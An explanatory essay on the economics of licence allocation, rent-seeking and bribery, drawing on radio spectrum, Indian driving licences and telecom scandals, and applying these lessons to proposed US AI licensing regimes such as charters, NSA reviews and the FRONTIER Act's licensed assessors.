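American radio licences are a useful comparison because the government has assigned them in several ways. From 1927, regulators held hearings to decide which applicant would best serve the "public interest". Applicants could improve their chances by paying lawyers and engineers to prepare their cases, and the losers got nothing in return. In *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Bazelon, Beider and Moore (1997) report that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took more than two years to assign the first cellular telephone licences, for the 30 largest markets, by this method.

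A hearing may be worth its cost if it finds a safer or more capable operator, but broadcasting hearings seem to have done little of this. In *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, Hazlett (1998) cites research showing that they did not produce the public-service programmes that were supposed to justify them. Bazelon and colleagues add that the public-interest standard could not distinguish between applicants with equally good claims.

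The FCC still had more than 1,400 cellular licences to assign, and Congress allowed it to use lotteries. Each citizen could enter once per market, and every applicant had to show that it had the money and skill to build a telephone network. "Application mills" sprang up to prepare the engineering and financial documents. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications. Hazlett, drawing on his 1993 study with Robert Michaels, reports that the contenders probably wasted between $500 million and $1 billion, or roughly $1,250 to $2,500 per application. He thought the Treasury had lost several times as much by giving the licences away, which would put the waste well below the licences' full value.

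Making lottery entries cheaper would not necessarily have reduced the total spent on them. If an entry costs $2,000 and the licence is worth $10 million, people can expect to gain by entering until there are 5,000 entrants, who together spend the full $10 million. At $200 an entry, up to 50,000 people might enter, for the same total cost. A free draw among a fixed group of qualified firms would avoid most of this waste, but the winner would still receive a private windfall. The licence might also go to the wrong firm, and a better one would then have to find the winner and buy the licence.

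A queue makes people compete by waiting. If a licence worth $10,000 goes to whoever waits longest, someone who values an hour at $20 could rationally wait up to 500 hours, and nobody else benefits from those hours. A waiting list that people join by filling in a form takes less of their time, but it favours those who heard about it early. First-come rules can make sense when people still have to discover a resource. In the early 1920s, American radio stations gained rights to a frequency by being the first to use it, and Hazlett thinks this worked better than an auction would have at that stage.

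In an auction, a contender improves its chance of winning by offering more money, and the government can spend what the winner pays. Posner saw this as the best argument for auctions, since the payment replaces lawyers' time that would otherwise be wasted. The FCC held its first auction in 1994. *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (2001), by Kwerel and Strack, who worked for the agency, reports that the FCC had held 32 auctions and raised more than $32 billion by February 2001. The first auction of licences for a new generation of mobile phones drew only 30 applicants, whereas a lottery for 30 of the smaller cellular licences had drawn more than 5,000 applications.

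Auctions can still go wrong. The FCC reserved one group of mobile licences for small businesses and let them pay over ten years on easy terms. These businesses bid more than $10 billion, but some soon defaulted, and the second-largest winner filed for bankruptcy protection owing $1.3 billion. Bazelon and colleagues blamed the generous credit rather than the auction itself.

Opponents of auctions also worried that the winners would pass the cost on to customers. Kwerel and Strack replied that a firm charges what the market will bear, whatever it paid for its licence. They reported that American cellular companies that won their licences in hearings or lotteries charged no less than companies that bought theirs.

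However, an auction does not undo the harm of an unnecessary restriction. Hazlett and Muñoz (2006) note in *A Welfare Analysis of Spectrum Allocation Policies* that rules favouring monopoly make licences more valuable but leave society worse off. In the example at the start of this section, the government could sell the sole licence for up to $1.8 billion, the value of $180 million a year discounted at 10 per cent, but customers would still lose $190 million a year. A government that needs the money may therefore be tempted to issue too few licences.

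### How holders keep rivals out

Once firms have their licences, they can gain by persuading the government not to issue more. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, George Stigler (1971) argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit instead of having it forced on them. Established firms often prefer barriers to entry to subsidies, because newcomers would share in a subsidy. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not admitted any new major carriers since its creation in 1938. A few firms with large stakes can organise more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little.

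The origins of American radio licensing fit this account. Under the first-come rules of the early 1920s, newcomers could start broadcasting on any unused frequency. According to Hazlett, commercial broadcasters themselves proposed the public-interest standard and accepted government oversight in exchange for protection from new competitors. The economist Harvey Levin later estimated that about 80 per cent of the profits of VHF television stations, which used the most valuable channels, came from the scarcity of licences.

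Politicians gained from the bargain too. The US Constitution prevented them from openly controlling what stations broadcast, but stations that feared for their licences often acted on hints. Officials can therefore use the threat of taking away a valuable licence to obtain political favours as well as good conduct.

The contest model helps to explain why incumbents tend to win. Suppose the only licence holder earns $100 million a year. If a rival entered, competition would push down prices and each firm would earn $30 million a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, entry would cost the incumbent $700 million and be worth $300 million to the rival. The incumbent would then spend $147 million on the contest and the rival $63 million, which gives the incumbent a 70 per cent chance of keeping the rival out. Customers might gain more from entry than either firm has at stake, but few of them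 would individually gain enough to join the contest.

Incumbents sometimes lose, which Stigler's theory has trouble explaining. Congress opened the airline industry to competition in 1978 over the objections of most established airlines. Incumbents who cannot stop a reform may still win an exemption from it. When Congress authorised spectrum auctions, it excluded broadcasting licences and the renewal of existing licences. New America's *The Art of Spectrum Lobbying* argues that incumbents have since obtained valuable new rights free of charge through lobbying that the public rarely notices.

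In testimony in 2003, Hazlett said that holders would stop investing in equipment and reputation if a rival could outbid them for the licence when it expired. This is a reasonable argument for exempting renewals from competitive bidding, but a licence is also worth more to holders who can count on renewal, which gives them more reason to keep rivals out.

### The transitional gains trap

Tullock's transitional gains trap makes reform even harder, because holders who paid full price for their licences never made an excess profit but would lose heavily if the market opened. In principle, customers could compensate them and still gain. Suppose a company paid $1 billion for a licence that yields $100 million a year because the government keeps rivals out. The restriction costs customers $120 million a year, more than the holder gains, because some people stop buying at the higher price. At the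 same 10% return, opening the market is worth $1.2 billion to customers, so they could pay the company $1 billion and still be $200 million better off. But someone would have to collect the money from them, and voters may resent paying a company to give up a privilege. Compensation would also make future privileges safer to own, and so more attractive to lobby for.

The holder's claim to a full refund is weaker because the price of the licence already reflects the risk of reform. A buyer who sees a 5 per cent chance each year that the government will end the restriction will pay only about $667 million for the licence. The licence earns $100 million a year, a 15 per cent return on that price, for as long as the restriction lasts. The five points above a normal 10 per cent return compensate the buyer for the risk of reform, so a government that refunded the whole price would compensate the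 buyer twice. This argument is harder to apply to someone like Mohammed Hoque, the New York taxi driver, who borrowed heavily and probably did not understand the risk.

### When governments lift entry restrictions

Early estimates of how much regulation raised prices were large but crude. Posner collected figures from other economists that put the increase at 11 per cent for milk, 62 per cent for road haulage and 66 per cent for air travel. Some of these industries also had direct controls on prices, so the figures do not isolate the effect of restricting entry. A more convincing test compares an industry before and after its restrictions end.

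For decades, Indian manufacturers needed a government licence to open a large factory, expand one or start making a new product. The government dropped this requirement for some industries in 1985 and for most of the others in 1991. *The Unequal Effects of Liberalization* (Aghion, Burgess and colleagues, 2008) compares how the same industries fared in different states. After the licences ended, industries grew faster in states whose labour laws favoured employers than in states whose laws favoured workers. Opening an industry may therefore achieve little if other rules still make it hard for firms to expand. The study compares output, so it does not show what happened to the quality of the goods.

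Many American states require a hospital to obtain a certificate of need before it opens an expensive service such as heart surgery. The regulator can refuse a fully qualified hospital if it judges that the area already has enough capacity, so the certificate works much like a capped licence. Supporters argue that this protects patients, because surgical teams do better with practice and a cap gives each team more operations.

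Some evidence supports certificate-of-need laws. Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues (2002) found in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that older patients were more likely to die after heart bypass surgery in states without these laws, where the average hospital did fewer of the operations. But states that keep the laws may differ from the others in many ways that affect survival.

Pennsylvania allows a cleaner test because it abolished its certificates in 1996. *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry* (Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad, 2010) found that more hospitals then began to offer heart surgery, and a larger share of patients went to the better surgeons. But opening new surgical programmes is expensive, and the paper concluded that society was neither much better nor much worse off overall.

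The cap had therefore been keeping some patients away from the best surgeons, but removing it brought no large net gain. Pennsylvania also published death rates for individual heart surgeons, which helped patients and their doctors tell good surgeons from bad ones. Where customers cannot judge safety for themselves, new entrants may find it easier to compete by cutting corners.

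## Bribery when officials control licences

A firm that wants a licence can pay the official who decides whether to grant it. Limiting the number of licences makes each one more valuable, which gives firms more reason to offer a bribe. But officials also collect bribes for permits that every qualified applicant can have, because they can delay an application or fail the applicant for no good reason.

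### The official as a monopolist

Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, modelled an official who sells permits the way a monopolist sells a product. Suppose the official can refuse anyone and runs no risk of punishment. The government charges $200 for a permit, and 1,000 − *P* businesses want one, where *P* is the total price in dollars, including any bribe. An honest official would issue 800 permits.

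If the official has to pass the $200 fee on to the treasury, the most profitable price is $600, which maximises *(P − 200)(1,000 − P)*. The official issues 400 permits and keeps $400 on each. Shleifer and Vishny call this corruption without theft, because the state still receives its fee on every permit.

In corruption with theft, the official hides the sale from the treasury and keeps the whole payment. The price that maximises the official's income, *P(1,000 − P)*, is then $500, which is $100 less than buyers paid before. If the official fee were $600, buyers would pay less than an honest official would charge. Such a discount makes theft harder to stop, because buyers who get it have no reason to complain, and competitors who pay the full fee may have to seek the same discount to survive.

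A bribe to waive a safety rule works in much the same way. The applicant saves the cost of complying, the official takes a share of the saving, and the people exposed to the danger don't know about the deal.

Many businesses need permission from more than one official. With no fee, *n* officials who each control an essential permit and set their bribes separately will each charge 1,000/(*n* + 1) dollars. Two officials charge $333 each, for a total of $667, compared with $500 if one person controlled both permits. Nine officials charge $100 each, or $900 in total, and only 100 businesses go ahead. The nine collect $90,000 between them, though one official controlling every permit could have collected $250,000. Each official ignores the bribes that the others lose when a business gives up. Shleifer and Vishny thought this helped to explain why corruption did more damage in Russia after the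 Communist Party lost control of it.

The small bribes that Indonesian truck drivers pay at checkpoints provide some evidence for this part of the model. When the number of checkpoints in Aceh province fell, the average bribe at checkpoints in neighbouring North Sumatra rose. The estimates imply that halving the checkpoints on a route would raise the average bribe by roughly 45 to 75 per cent, but drivers would still pay less in total, as the model predicts.

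Bribes fall if several officials can issue the same permit. An applicant who is asked for a bribe can go to another official, so officials undercut one another until the bribe disappears. Shleifer and Vishny gave American passports as an example. But officials who can steal the government's fee will also compete by discounting it, and officials who can waive a safety test may compete by being lenient. Letting applicants choose their licensing office can therefore reduce extortion, but it is risky for safety unless someone checks the officials' decisions.

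### Entry rules across countries

In *The Regulation of Entry*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2002) counted the procedures that 85 countries required by law in 1999 before a new company could open. Canada required two procedures, which took two days. Mozambique required 19, which took at least 149 business days. The average country required about ten procedures and 47 business days, and charged fees equal to 47 per cent of annual income per head.

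Djankov and colleagues compared the procedures that countries require for starting a business to find out whom the rules benefit. If the rules protect the public, countries with more procedures should have better products and less pollution. If established firms obtained the rules to keep out competitors, as Stigler argued, those countries should have less competition. A third theory, the "tollbooth" theory, is that officials create requirements so that they can charge people for getting past them. Countries with more procedures had much more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but no better products, pollution records or health.

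This is a correlation between countries, and it has several possible explanations. Officials might invent procedures in order to collect bribes, or weak courts might lead to both corruption and heavy regulation. Poor countries may also have copied rules from rich ones without the means to enforce them honestly. The corruption measure averages surveys of how corrupt people think a country is, and people who have had to go through many procedures may overestimate corruption.

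Djankov and colleagues raised some of these objections themselves and tried to address them by examining which governments regulate most. Countries with more political rights and tighter limits on their leaders had fewer procedures, after allowing for income. If the procedures protected the public, the governments most answerable to the public should have had more of them. This favours the tollbooth theory, although governments can differ in many other ways that affect both their accountability and the number of procedures.

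The study also provides little evidence about licences for dangerous activities, because it was designed around an ordinary firm exempt from industry-specific rules. Countries required about ten procedures on average, of which only about 0.5 concerned safety, health or the environment. The finding that general paperwork does not improve public health therefore does not show that nuclear licensing fails to improve it.

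A rule can be useful even where there is corruption. Acemoglu and Verdier argue in *The Choice Between Market Failures and Corruption* that intervention creates room for corruption because it moves resources from one party to another. A government may then have to accept some bribery, or pay officials extra to prevent it, in order to correct a worse problem.

Higher profits at licensed firms could either increase or reduce corruption. Ades and Di Tella (1999), in *Rents, Competition, and Corruption*, point out that firms with little competition earn more, so tax inspectors and regulators have more to gain by demanding a share. But when more money is at stake, the public also has more reason to monitor its officials. In the paper's comparison of countries, the first effect seemed to be larger, since corruption was higher where domestic firms faced less foreign competition. Causation could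 also run the other way, because corrupt officials may sell protection from imports.

Natural resources provide slightly better evidence on whether rents cause corruption, because no official can create an oil field in order to take bribes from it. Neudorfer's *Commodities and Corruption* (2018) lists several studies, including Ades and Di Tella's, that found more corruption in resource-rich countries, though these countries may have weaker institutions for other reasons. Troesken's *Competition and Corruption* reached a similar conclusion from 150 years of industrial history, and suggested that firms in highly competitive markets cannot afford corruption.

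### Delhi's driving licences

An experiment in Delhi gives much better evidence of cause and effect. Driving licences there are qualification licences, so the government can issue any number of them. Applicants must be at least 18, prove their age and address, pass a written test, wait at least 30 days and then pass a road test.

In 2004 and 2005 the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank, followed 822 men as they applied for driving licences. *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006) describes how the researchers divided the men at random into three groups. They offered one group a bonus of 2,000 rupees, about a third of a typical monthly salary, for getting the permanent licence within 31 days of the temporary one. A second group got up to 15 free driving lessons. The comparison group got neither. Everyone who got a licence was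 then given a surprise driving test by examiners who did not know which group he was in.

Men in the bonus group were 28 percentage points more likely to get a licence than men in the comparison group, of whom 37 per cent succeeded, and they got it 18 days sooner. Part of the gap arose because more of them tried, but among men who tried, the gap was still 17 points. However, they had not learned to drive any sooner. In the surprise test, 69 per cent of licence holders in the bonus group failed automatically, as did 61 per cent in the comparison group. These men could not answer basic questions, such as which pedal was the brake, and the examiner refused to take them on the road.

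| | Comparison group | Bonus group | Lesson group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence holders who failed the surprise test | 61% | 69% | 11% |
| Licence holders who used an agent | about 78% | about 78% | 59% |
| *Only those who began without an agent and took the official road test:* | | | |
| Got the licence without a retest or an agent | 65% | 67% | 68% |
| Failed the surprise test | 35% | 44% | 12% |

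Most of these men got their licences through agents, who are illegal but easy to find. Agents approached the average successful applicant 2.7 times. Among licence holders, 94 per cent of those without an agent took the official road test, compared with 12 per cent of those with one. The official fees were 450 rupees, or about $10. Applicants without an agent spent about 580 rupees in total, and using an agent added about 720 rupees. Only seven people reported paying an official directly.

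The last two rows of the table suggest why even good drivers hired agents. About a third of those who took the official test without an agent had to retake it or hire one, and this share was almost the same in all three groups, although the men who had taken lessons drove far better. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that officials were failing people arbitrarily to push them towards agents. This works only if most officials do it, because every applicant who passes easily makes agents less necessary, so it may require some collusion among the officials.

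To find out which rules people could pay to get around, the researchers sent actors with different stories to 224 agents. Every agent who heard that the actor could not drive offered to get him a licence anyway, for only about 60 rupees more than the usual price of roughly 1,280. Only half could help an actor who had no proof of address. Just 8 per cent could get the licence in under 30 days, and they charged much more for it. The ability to drive was the most important requirement but the easiest to avoid, because it was the hardest to verify. An official's superiors can later check a date or a document in the file, but not whether an applicant parked a car properly.

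Competition among the agents probably kept their prices close together, but it did nothing to keep bad drivers off the road. Applicants could not look for an honest official elsewhere, because each had to use the office for his own district.

The researchers did not see agents pay officials, though their audit produced some evidence of such payments. The difference in driving ability between the bonus and comparison groups is too small to be statistically reliable, so the bonus may not have made licence holders any worse at driving. The experiment also did not measure accidents. The working paper found that the lesson group was not significantly more likely to get licences than the comparison group, but the abstract of the published version, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (2007), reports that it was more likely, so skill may have helped somewhat. None of this changes the main result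 that most licence holders who had not been given lessons could not identify a car's basic controls.

According to The Better India, Delhi's transport department later planned to replace examiners' decisions with automated driving tests by mid-2018, to stop people from paying to avoid the test. Automated tests make bribery harder, provided that nobody can get a licence without taking one.

### What a bribe can buy

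Delhi's licences had no scarcity value, so scarcity cannot be necessary for bribery. The most an applicant would pay for an official's help is the value of the licence multiplied by the increase in the applicant's chance of getting it. If a licence is worth $1 billion and an official can raise that chance from 25 to 75 per cent, the help is worth up to $500 million. If clear rules mean that the official can change the chance by only one percentage point, it is worth up to $10 million. Scarcity raises the value of the licence and discretion raises the official's influence over who gets it, so an official with almost no discretion has little to sell even if the licence is very valuable.

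An official who can delay a licence can sell faster approval as well as approval itself. An applicant who is certain to be approved, and expects to earn $2 million a month afterwards, would pay up to $8 million to be approved four months sooner.

The bribe an official will accept also depends on what the official stands to lose if caught, which Becker and Stigler wanted to increase with extra pay. An official who is almost never caught might accept a bribe of a few dollars, as seems to have happened in Delhi.

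Three well-known scandals involved different combinations of these causes. The first concerned generic drugs, copies of medicines whose patents have expired. A 1984 law let American manufacturers sell them without repeating the original clinical trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received a large number of applications. The agency did not limit how many companies could copy a drug, but the first to reach pharmacies could win customers before its competitors arrived. Mylan, a manufacturer, suspected that the agency was favouring its rivals, so it hired private detectives and took their findings to Congress. In 1989 FDA employees who handled these applications pleaded guilty to taking illegal payments from drug companies.

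The companies mainly wanted speed. An early approval was worth most if rivals had to wait, so officials who controlled the order of the queue could create a temporary scarcity even though approvals were unlimited. The investigation also uncovered fraud that did not depend on bribes. One company, Bolar, had submitted the brand-name drug for testing in place of its own copy. An honest reviewer could have approved that application because the data looked fine. Congress responded in 1992 with a law that lets the FDA bar convicted people and companies from the approval process, a threat much like losing a licence.

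Michigan's licensing of medical marijuana businesses was open to bribery because officials had discretion over who got a licence. From 2017 to 2019 a five-member state board made these decisions by judging such things as an applicant's integrity and finances, on which reasonable people can disagree. The state set no overall limit on licences, although towns could limit them or refuse to allow the businesses. Rick Johnson, the board's chairman and a former speaker of the state's House of Representatives, pleaded guilty in 2023 to taking at least $110,000 in bribes, and a judge sentenced him to 55 months in prison. Two lobbyists and a businessman also pleaded guilty.

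Johnson had only one of the board's five votes, but he could also give applicants inside information and help with their applications. When a board decides by majority, no single member can hold up an applicant by refusing, as an official can in a chain of separate permits. But a bribed member's vote can go unnoticed when colleagues vote the same way for honest reasons. Michigan's governor abolished the board in 2019 and gave its work to a state agency. The agency's officials may be easier to supervise, but they still had discretion over licences.

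Scarcity mattered most in the case of India's 2008 telecom licences, because mobile companies need radio spectrum, which is limited. The government issued 122 licences at a price set in 2001, about 16.6 billion rupees for a nationwide set. At an auction in 2010, a nationwide set of licences for newer, third-generation services sold for about ten times as much. The two kinds of spectrum are not equivalent, but the earlier price was almost certainly too low. The national auditor estimated that the treasury might have lost as much as 1.76 trillion rupees, or nearly $40 billion.

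A lower official price lets an official collect a larger bribe. In the model without theft, cutting the permit fee from $200 to zero raises the bribe from $400 to $500. A low price also attracts more applicants than there is spectrum for, so someone has to choose among them. India's telecom ministry said it would award licences first come, first served, but it brought forward the cut-off date after companies had applied and gave applicants only hours to produce their payments. Companies that knew in advance could prepare their bank drafts in time.

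The Supreme Court cancelled all 122 licences in 2012 because it found the process arbitrary and unconstitutional. Some foreign companies that had since paid heavily for shares in the winners lost their licences too. Prosecutors charged the former telecom minister, A. Raja, and others with corruption, and alleged that one winner's associates had paid 2 billion rupees to a television company linked to his party. In 2017 a trial judge acquitted all of them for lack of proof, and in 2024 the Delhi High Court agreed to hear the prosecution's appeal. The acquittals are compatible with the cancellation because the Supreme Court had to decide only whether the allocation was lawful, not whether particular people had committed crimes. Bribery has not been proven, but the case shows how much money a minister can control by setting a low price for licences and choosing who gets them.

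The corrupt spectrum allocation seems to have done customers little harm. *The Impact of Corruption on Consumer Markets* (Sukhtankar 2015) found that it had at worst no effect on the number of subscribers, prices, usage, competition or quality. The market was competitive, and companies that could not run a network could bring in or sell to others that could. The main loser was the treasury. This is a reason not to assume that a corrupt allocation produces bad service, but it doesn't carry over easily to safety licences. A better company can buy spectrum from an incompetent one, whereas a man in Delhi who cannot drive will not sell his licence to someone who can, and his driving endangers pedestrians who had no part in the transaction.

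### Why prosecutions do not give a rate

The share of licences that lead to a bribery conviction mostly reflects how hard the police looked. Suppose prosecutors convict officials over ten licences out of 1,000. If they catch half of all offenders, there were 20 corrupt decisions, a rate of 2 per cent. If they catch one in 50, there were 500, a rate of 50 per cent. A rise in convictions could likewise mean either more bribery or better detection.

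The cases that come to light are also unusual. The generic-drug scandal emerged because a rival company had the money and motive to hire investigators. A frustrated applicant might report an official who demands money for an ordinary permit, but when both sides gain from a bribe at the public's expense, neither will want to report it. Prosecutions are therefore likely to miss many of the bribes that weaken safety rules. They can also lead people to overestimate bribery when accusations attract far more attention than a later acquittal.

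Estimating a bribery rate requires a sample of applicants chosen before anyone knows whether they will pay. The Delhi study had such a sample, but its rate still depends on whether hiring an agent counts as bribery. About 2 per cent of the successful applicants said they had bribed an official directly, while more than 70 per cent had hired an agent.

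## What proposed AI licences would make scarce

None of the main proposals for licensing AI would cap the number of developers the way Victoria caps the number of casinos. Licences could still be scarce if officials can reject qualified companies, if small companies can't afford to comply, or if every developer needs a review from one of a few qualified assessors. The proposals differ in which of these causes of scarcity they would create and who would profit from it.

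### Charters for every AI company

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Two months later, Markus Anderljung and his co-authors described licences for developing and deploying models in *Frontier AI Regulation*. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in which an independent body would license the developers of advanced general-purpose models. None of these proposals included a limit on the number of licences, and Congress has not created any AI licence.

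The most far-reaching current proposal is Democratic Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act, released in October 2026, which would require every AI company in the United States to hold a federal charter. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The government could revoke a charter for serious misconduct, which Common Dreams likened to a corporate death penalty. Charters would need reapproval every ten years, and high-risk systems would need separate federal approval before release.

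Jayapal has not yet turned the framework into a bill. The framework does not define "AI company", so nobody can tell how many businesses would need a charter.

The main source of scarcity in Jayapal's proposal is discretionary approval. She modelled the system on national bank charters, but a federal agency grants those rather than Congress. Her rule for large companies looks more like the early nineteenth-century system, in which state legislatures passed a separate law to charter each new bank. Some applicants bribed legislators to get a charter. In 1838 New York replaced this discretionary licence with a qualification licence, which let anyone who met set conditions open a bank.

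Congress's time would be scarce even if every member were honest. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills in one bipartisan AI package had reached the House floor by mid-September, two months after most of them cleared committee. A company waiting for its charter would compete with such bills for Congress's time.

The $1 billion threshold could also discourage growth. Suppose a company worth $900 million could expand and become worth $1.2 billion, but would have to close and sell its assets for $200 million if Congress refused it a charter. With an 80 per cent chance of approval, the company would be worth $1 billion on average after expanding, a gain of $100 million instead of $300 million. With a 70 per cent chance, it would gain nothing on average. It might prefer to sell itself to a rival that already had a charter.

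Companies below the threshold would still need an independent chief safety officer and board seats for a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. These fixed costs would burden the smallest companies most.

Jayapal's framework would also limit concentration directly. A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both, and a chartered company could not run a search engine or a social network. These rules would stop cloud companies from favouring their own models, which should help independent developers. But they would also keep out some of the few businesses rich enough to challenge the leaders. Amazon, for example, rents out computing power and develops its own Nova models, so it would presumably have to give up one of them.

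### Government reviews before release

A government can review each model without licensing the company that makes it. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before releasing them. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers could generally release a model only if they followed the agency's recommendations. The bill is with two House committees.

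The scarce resource is reviewers' time, but the bill lets a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline. Officials could not hold up a model indefinitely, so they would have less to sell than the officials who controlled the queue for generic drugs. But a shortage of reviewers would weaken safety instead of delaying releases. If the agency could review two models a month and developers submitted three, about a third of the models would eventually reach the public without a completed review.

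President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that this framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so it creates no legal scarcity.

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The government calls this registration, but officials test the services and can hold them back, so it works more like a discretionary licence. China does not cap the number of registered services, and the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 by the end of 2024. Approval was evidently not very scarce, although this count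 does not measure how many other applicants officials delayed or discouraged.

### Licensing the assessors instead

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would license assessors instead of developers. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence to assess their safety practices. Smaller developers would have fewer duties, and those that have never trained a frontier model would have none.

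| Tier | Which developers it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, or has begun to | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register and pay a fee |
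| Very large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over the past 36 months | Retain a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

Registration would keep out hardly anyone. A large developer would need it to operate a frontier model, as it would a licence, but would only have to disclose its owners and contact details and pay the fee. The bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a complete application.

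The government's strongest power would apply to models, not companies. The Secretary of Commerce could order any frontier developer to stop developing, releasing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping control. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it repeatedly, but would need a new finding of imminent risk each time. Disobeying an order could cost a developer $10 million a day.

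An order would normally cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. The developer could still sell its other products. The federal government, including the President, would have no other legal way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Growing past a threshold

The FRONTIER Act would cost small entrants little, but its duties increase in steps. A company that has just become a large developer may have had only $50 million in revenue over three years, or about $17 million a year. If an audit and a safety framework cost $5 million a year, they would take 30 per cent of that revenue. But the company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI over the same period, so they would add only 1.5 per cent to its yearly spending. Investors who can fund that development can probably also pay for the audit.

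Moving into the top tier could matter more for some decisions. Suppose assessments would cost a very large developer $50 million a year, and a company just below the threshold is considering a product that would earn $30 million a year but take it over the threshold. The company would reject the product, whereas a rival already above the threshold would launch it. Carrying out the assessor's recommendations could also cost far more than the assessment itself.

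The duties apply only to developers that meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A new laboratory could spend $20 billion training the world's most capable model and still not need a licensed assessor until its revenue passed $5 billion. If it sold nothing, it would not need a yearly audit either. A laboratory owned by a large company would usually not be exempt, because the revenue test includes affiliates. The exemption makes it easier for independent rivals to enter, but it ties safety duties to sales when the danger may come from a model that the developer has not yet sold.

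The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. The policy framework behind it would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The research budget test would bring the new laboratory in the example under the rules before it sold anything. Outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and regularly review each developer. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the danger was foreseeable and near. Officials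 would therefore have little discretion, and any scarcity would come from the cost of compliance or a lack of evaluators.

The FRONTIER Act may change considerably before Congress votes on it. Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, such as audits and incident reports. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the bill. It would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Both changes could increase demand for assessors.

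Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if the current Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Republicans hold the White House.

### Too few assessors

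Licensing assessors instead of developers can create a new group of licence holders whose services are scarce. The FRONTIER Act sets no limit on their number, but its conditions are demanding. Applicants must be independent of the AI industry, although many of the people who know how to test frontier models work in it. They must also show that their methods can keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one that the model's benefits outweigh. Experts disagree about how to measure both the risks and the benefits, so officials would have to use their judgement.

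Gottheimer wants the government to do the testing and says outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do it instead. He has a rival bill to promote, but if he is right about capacity, even a modest legal requirement could produce a shortage.

The FRONTIER Act would not require very large developers to have an assessor until a year after the government first licensed one with room for a client. This avoids requiring an assessment that nobody can provide, but a single assessor with room for one client would be enough to start the one-year period for all of these developers.

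Suppose that five developers each need an assessor and that each assessment costs $10 million a year. If the assessors have room for six clients, competition should keep the fee close to $10 million. If they have room for only four, one developer will go without and risk a fine of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. Each developer would pay almost that much to avoid being left out. The four contracts could then yield the assessors a scarcity rent of about $1.4 billion a year for no extra work. Actual fees would probably be much lower, because a court might not impose the full fine on a company that had tried to find an assessor and failed.

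High fees should attract new assessors, since the licences are not capped. Until enough of them arrive, much of the rent may go to skilled testers, through higher pay, rather than to their employers. The bill would help newcomers gain experience by letting them carry out the yearly audits of large developers, which require no licence, or work as subcontractors for a licensed organisation. GAO, Congress's audit agency, would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of licensed assessors and on any barriers to entry. It could warn Congress about a shortage but could not issue licences itself.

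Uncertainty about how long the rules will last could prolong a shortage. The bill grew out of a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft's assessment rules would have expired after three years. Suppose an assessor must invest $50 million in staff and equipment to earn $10 million a year above its running costs. Discounted at 10 per cent, three years of that income is worth about $25 million, so the investment would lose money. Income that continued indefinitely would be worth $100 million. The July bill has no expiry date, which gives assessors more reason to invest, although a future Congress could still repeal the rules.

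### Competition among private regulators

The idea of licensing private assessors predates these bills. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, proposed that governments set safety outcomes and license private regulators, which would compete for developers' business. Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules and that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods.

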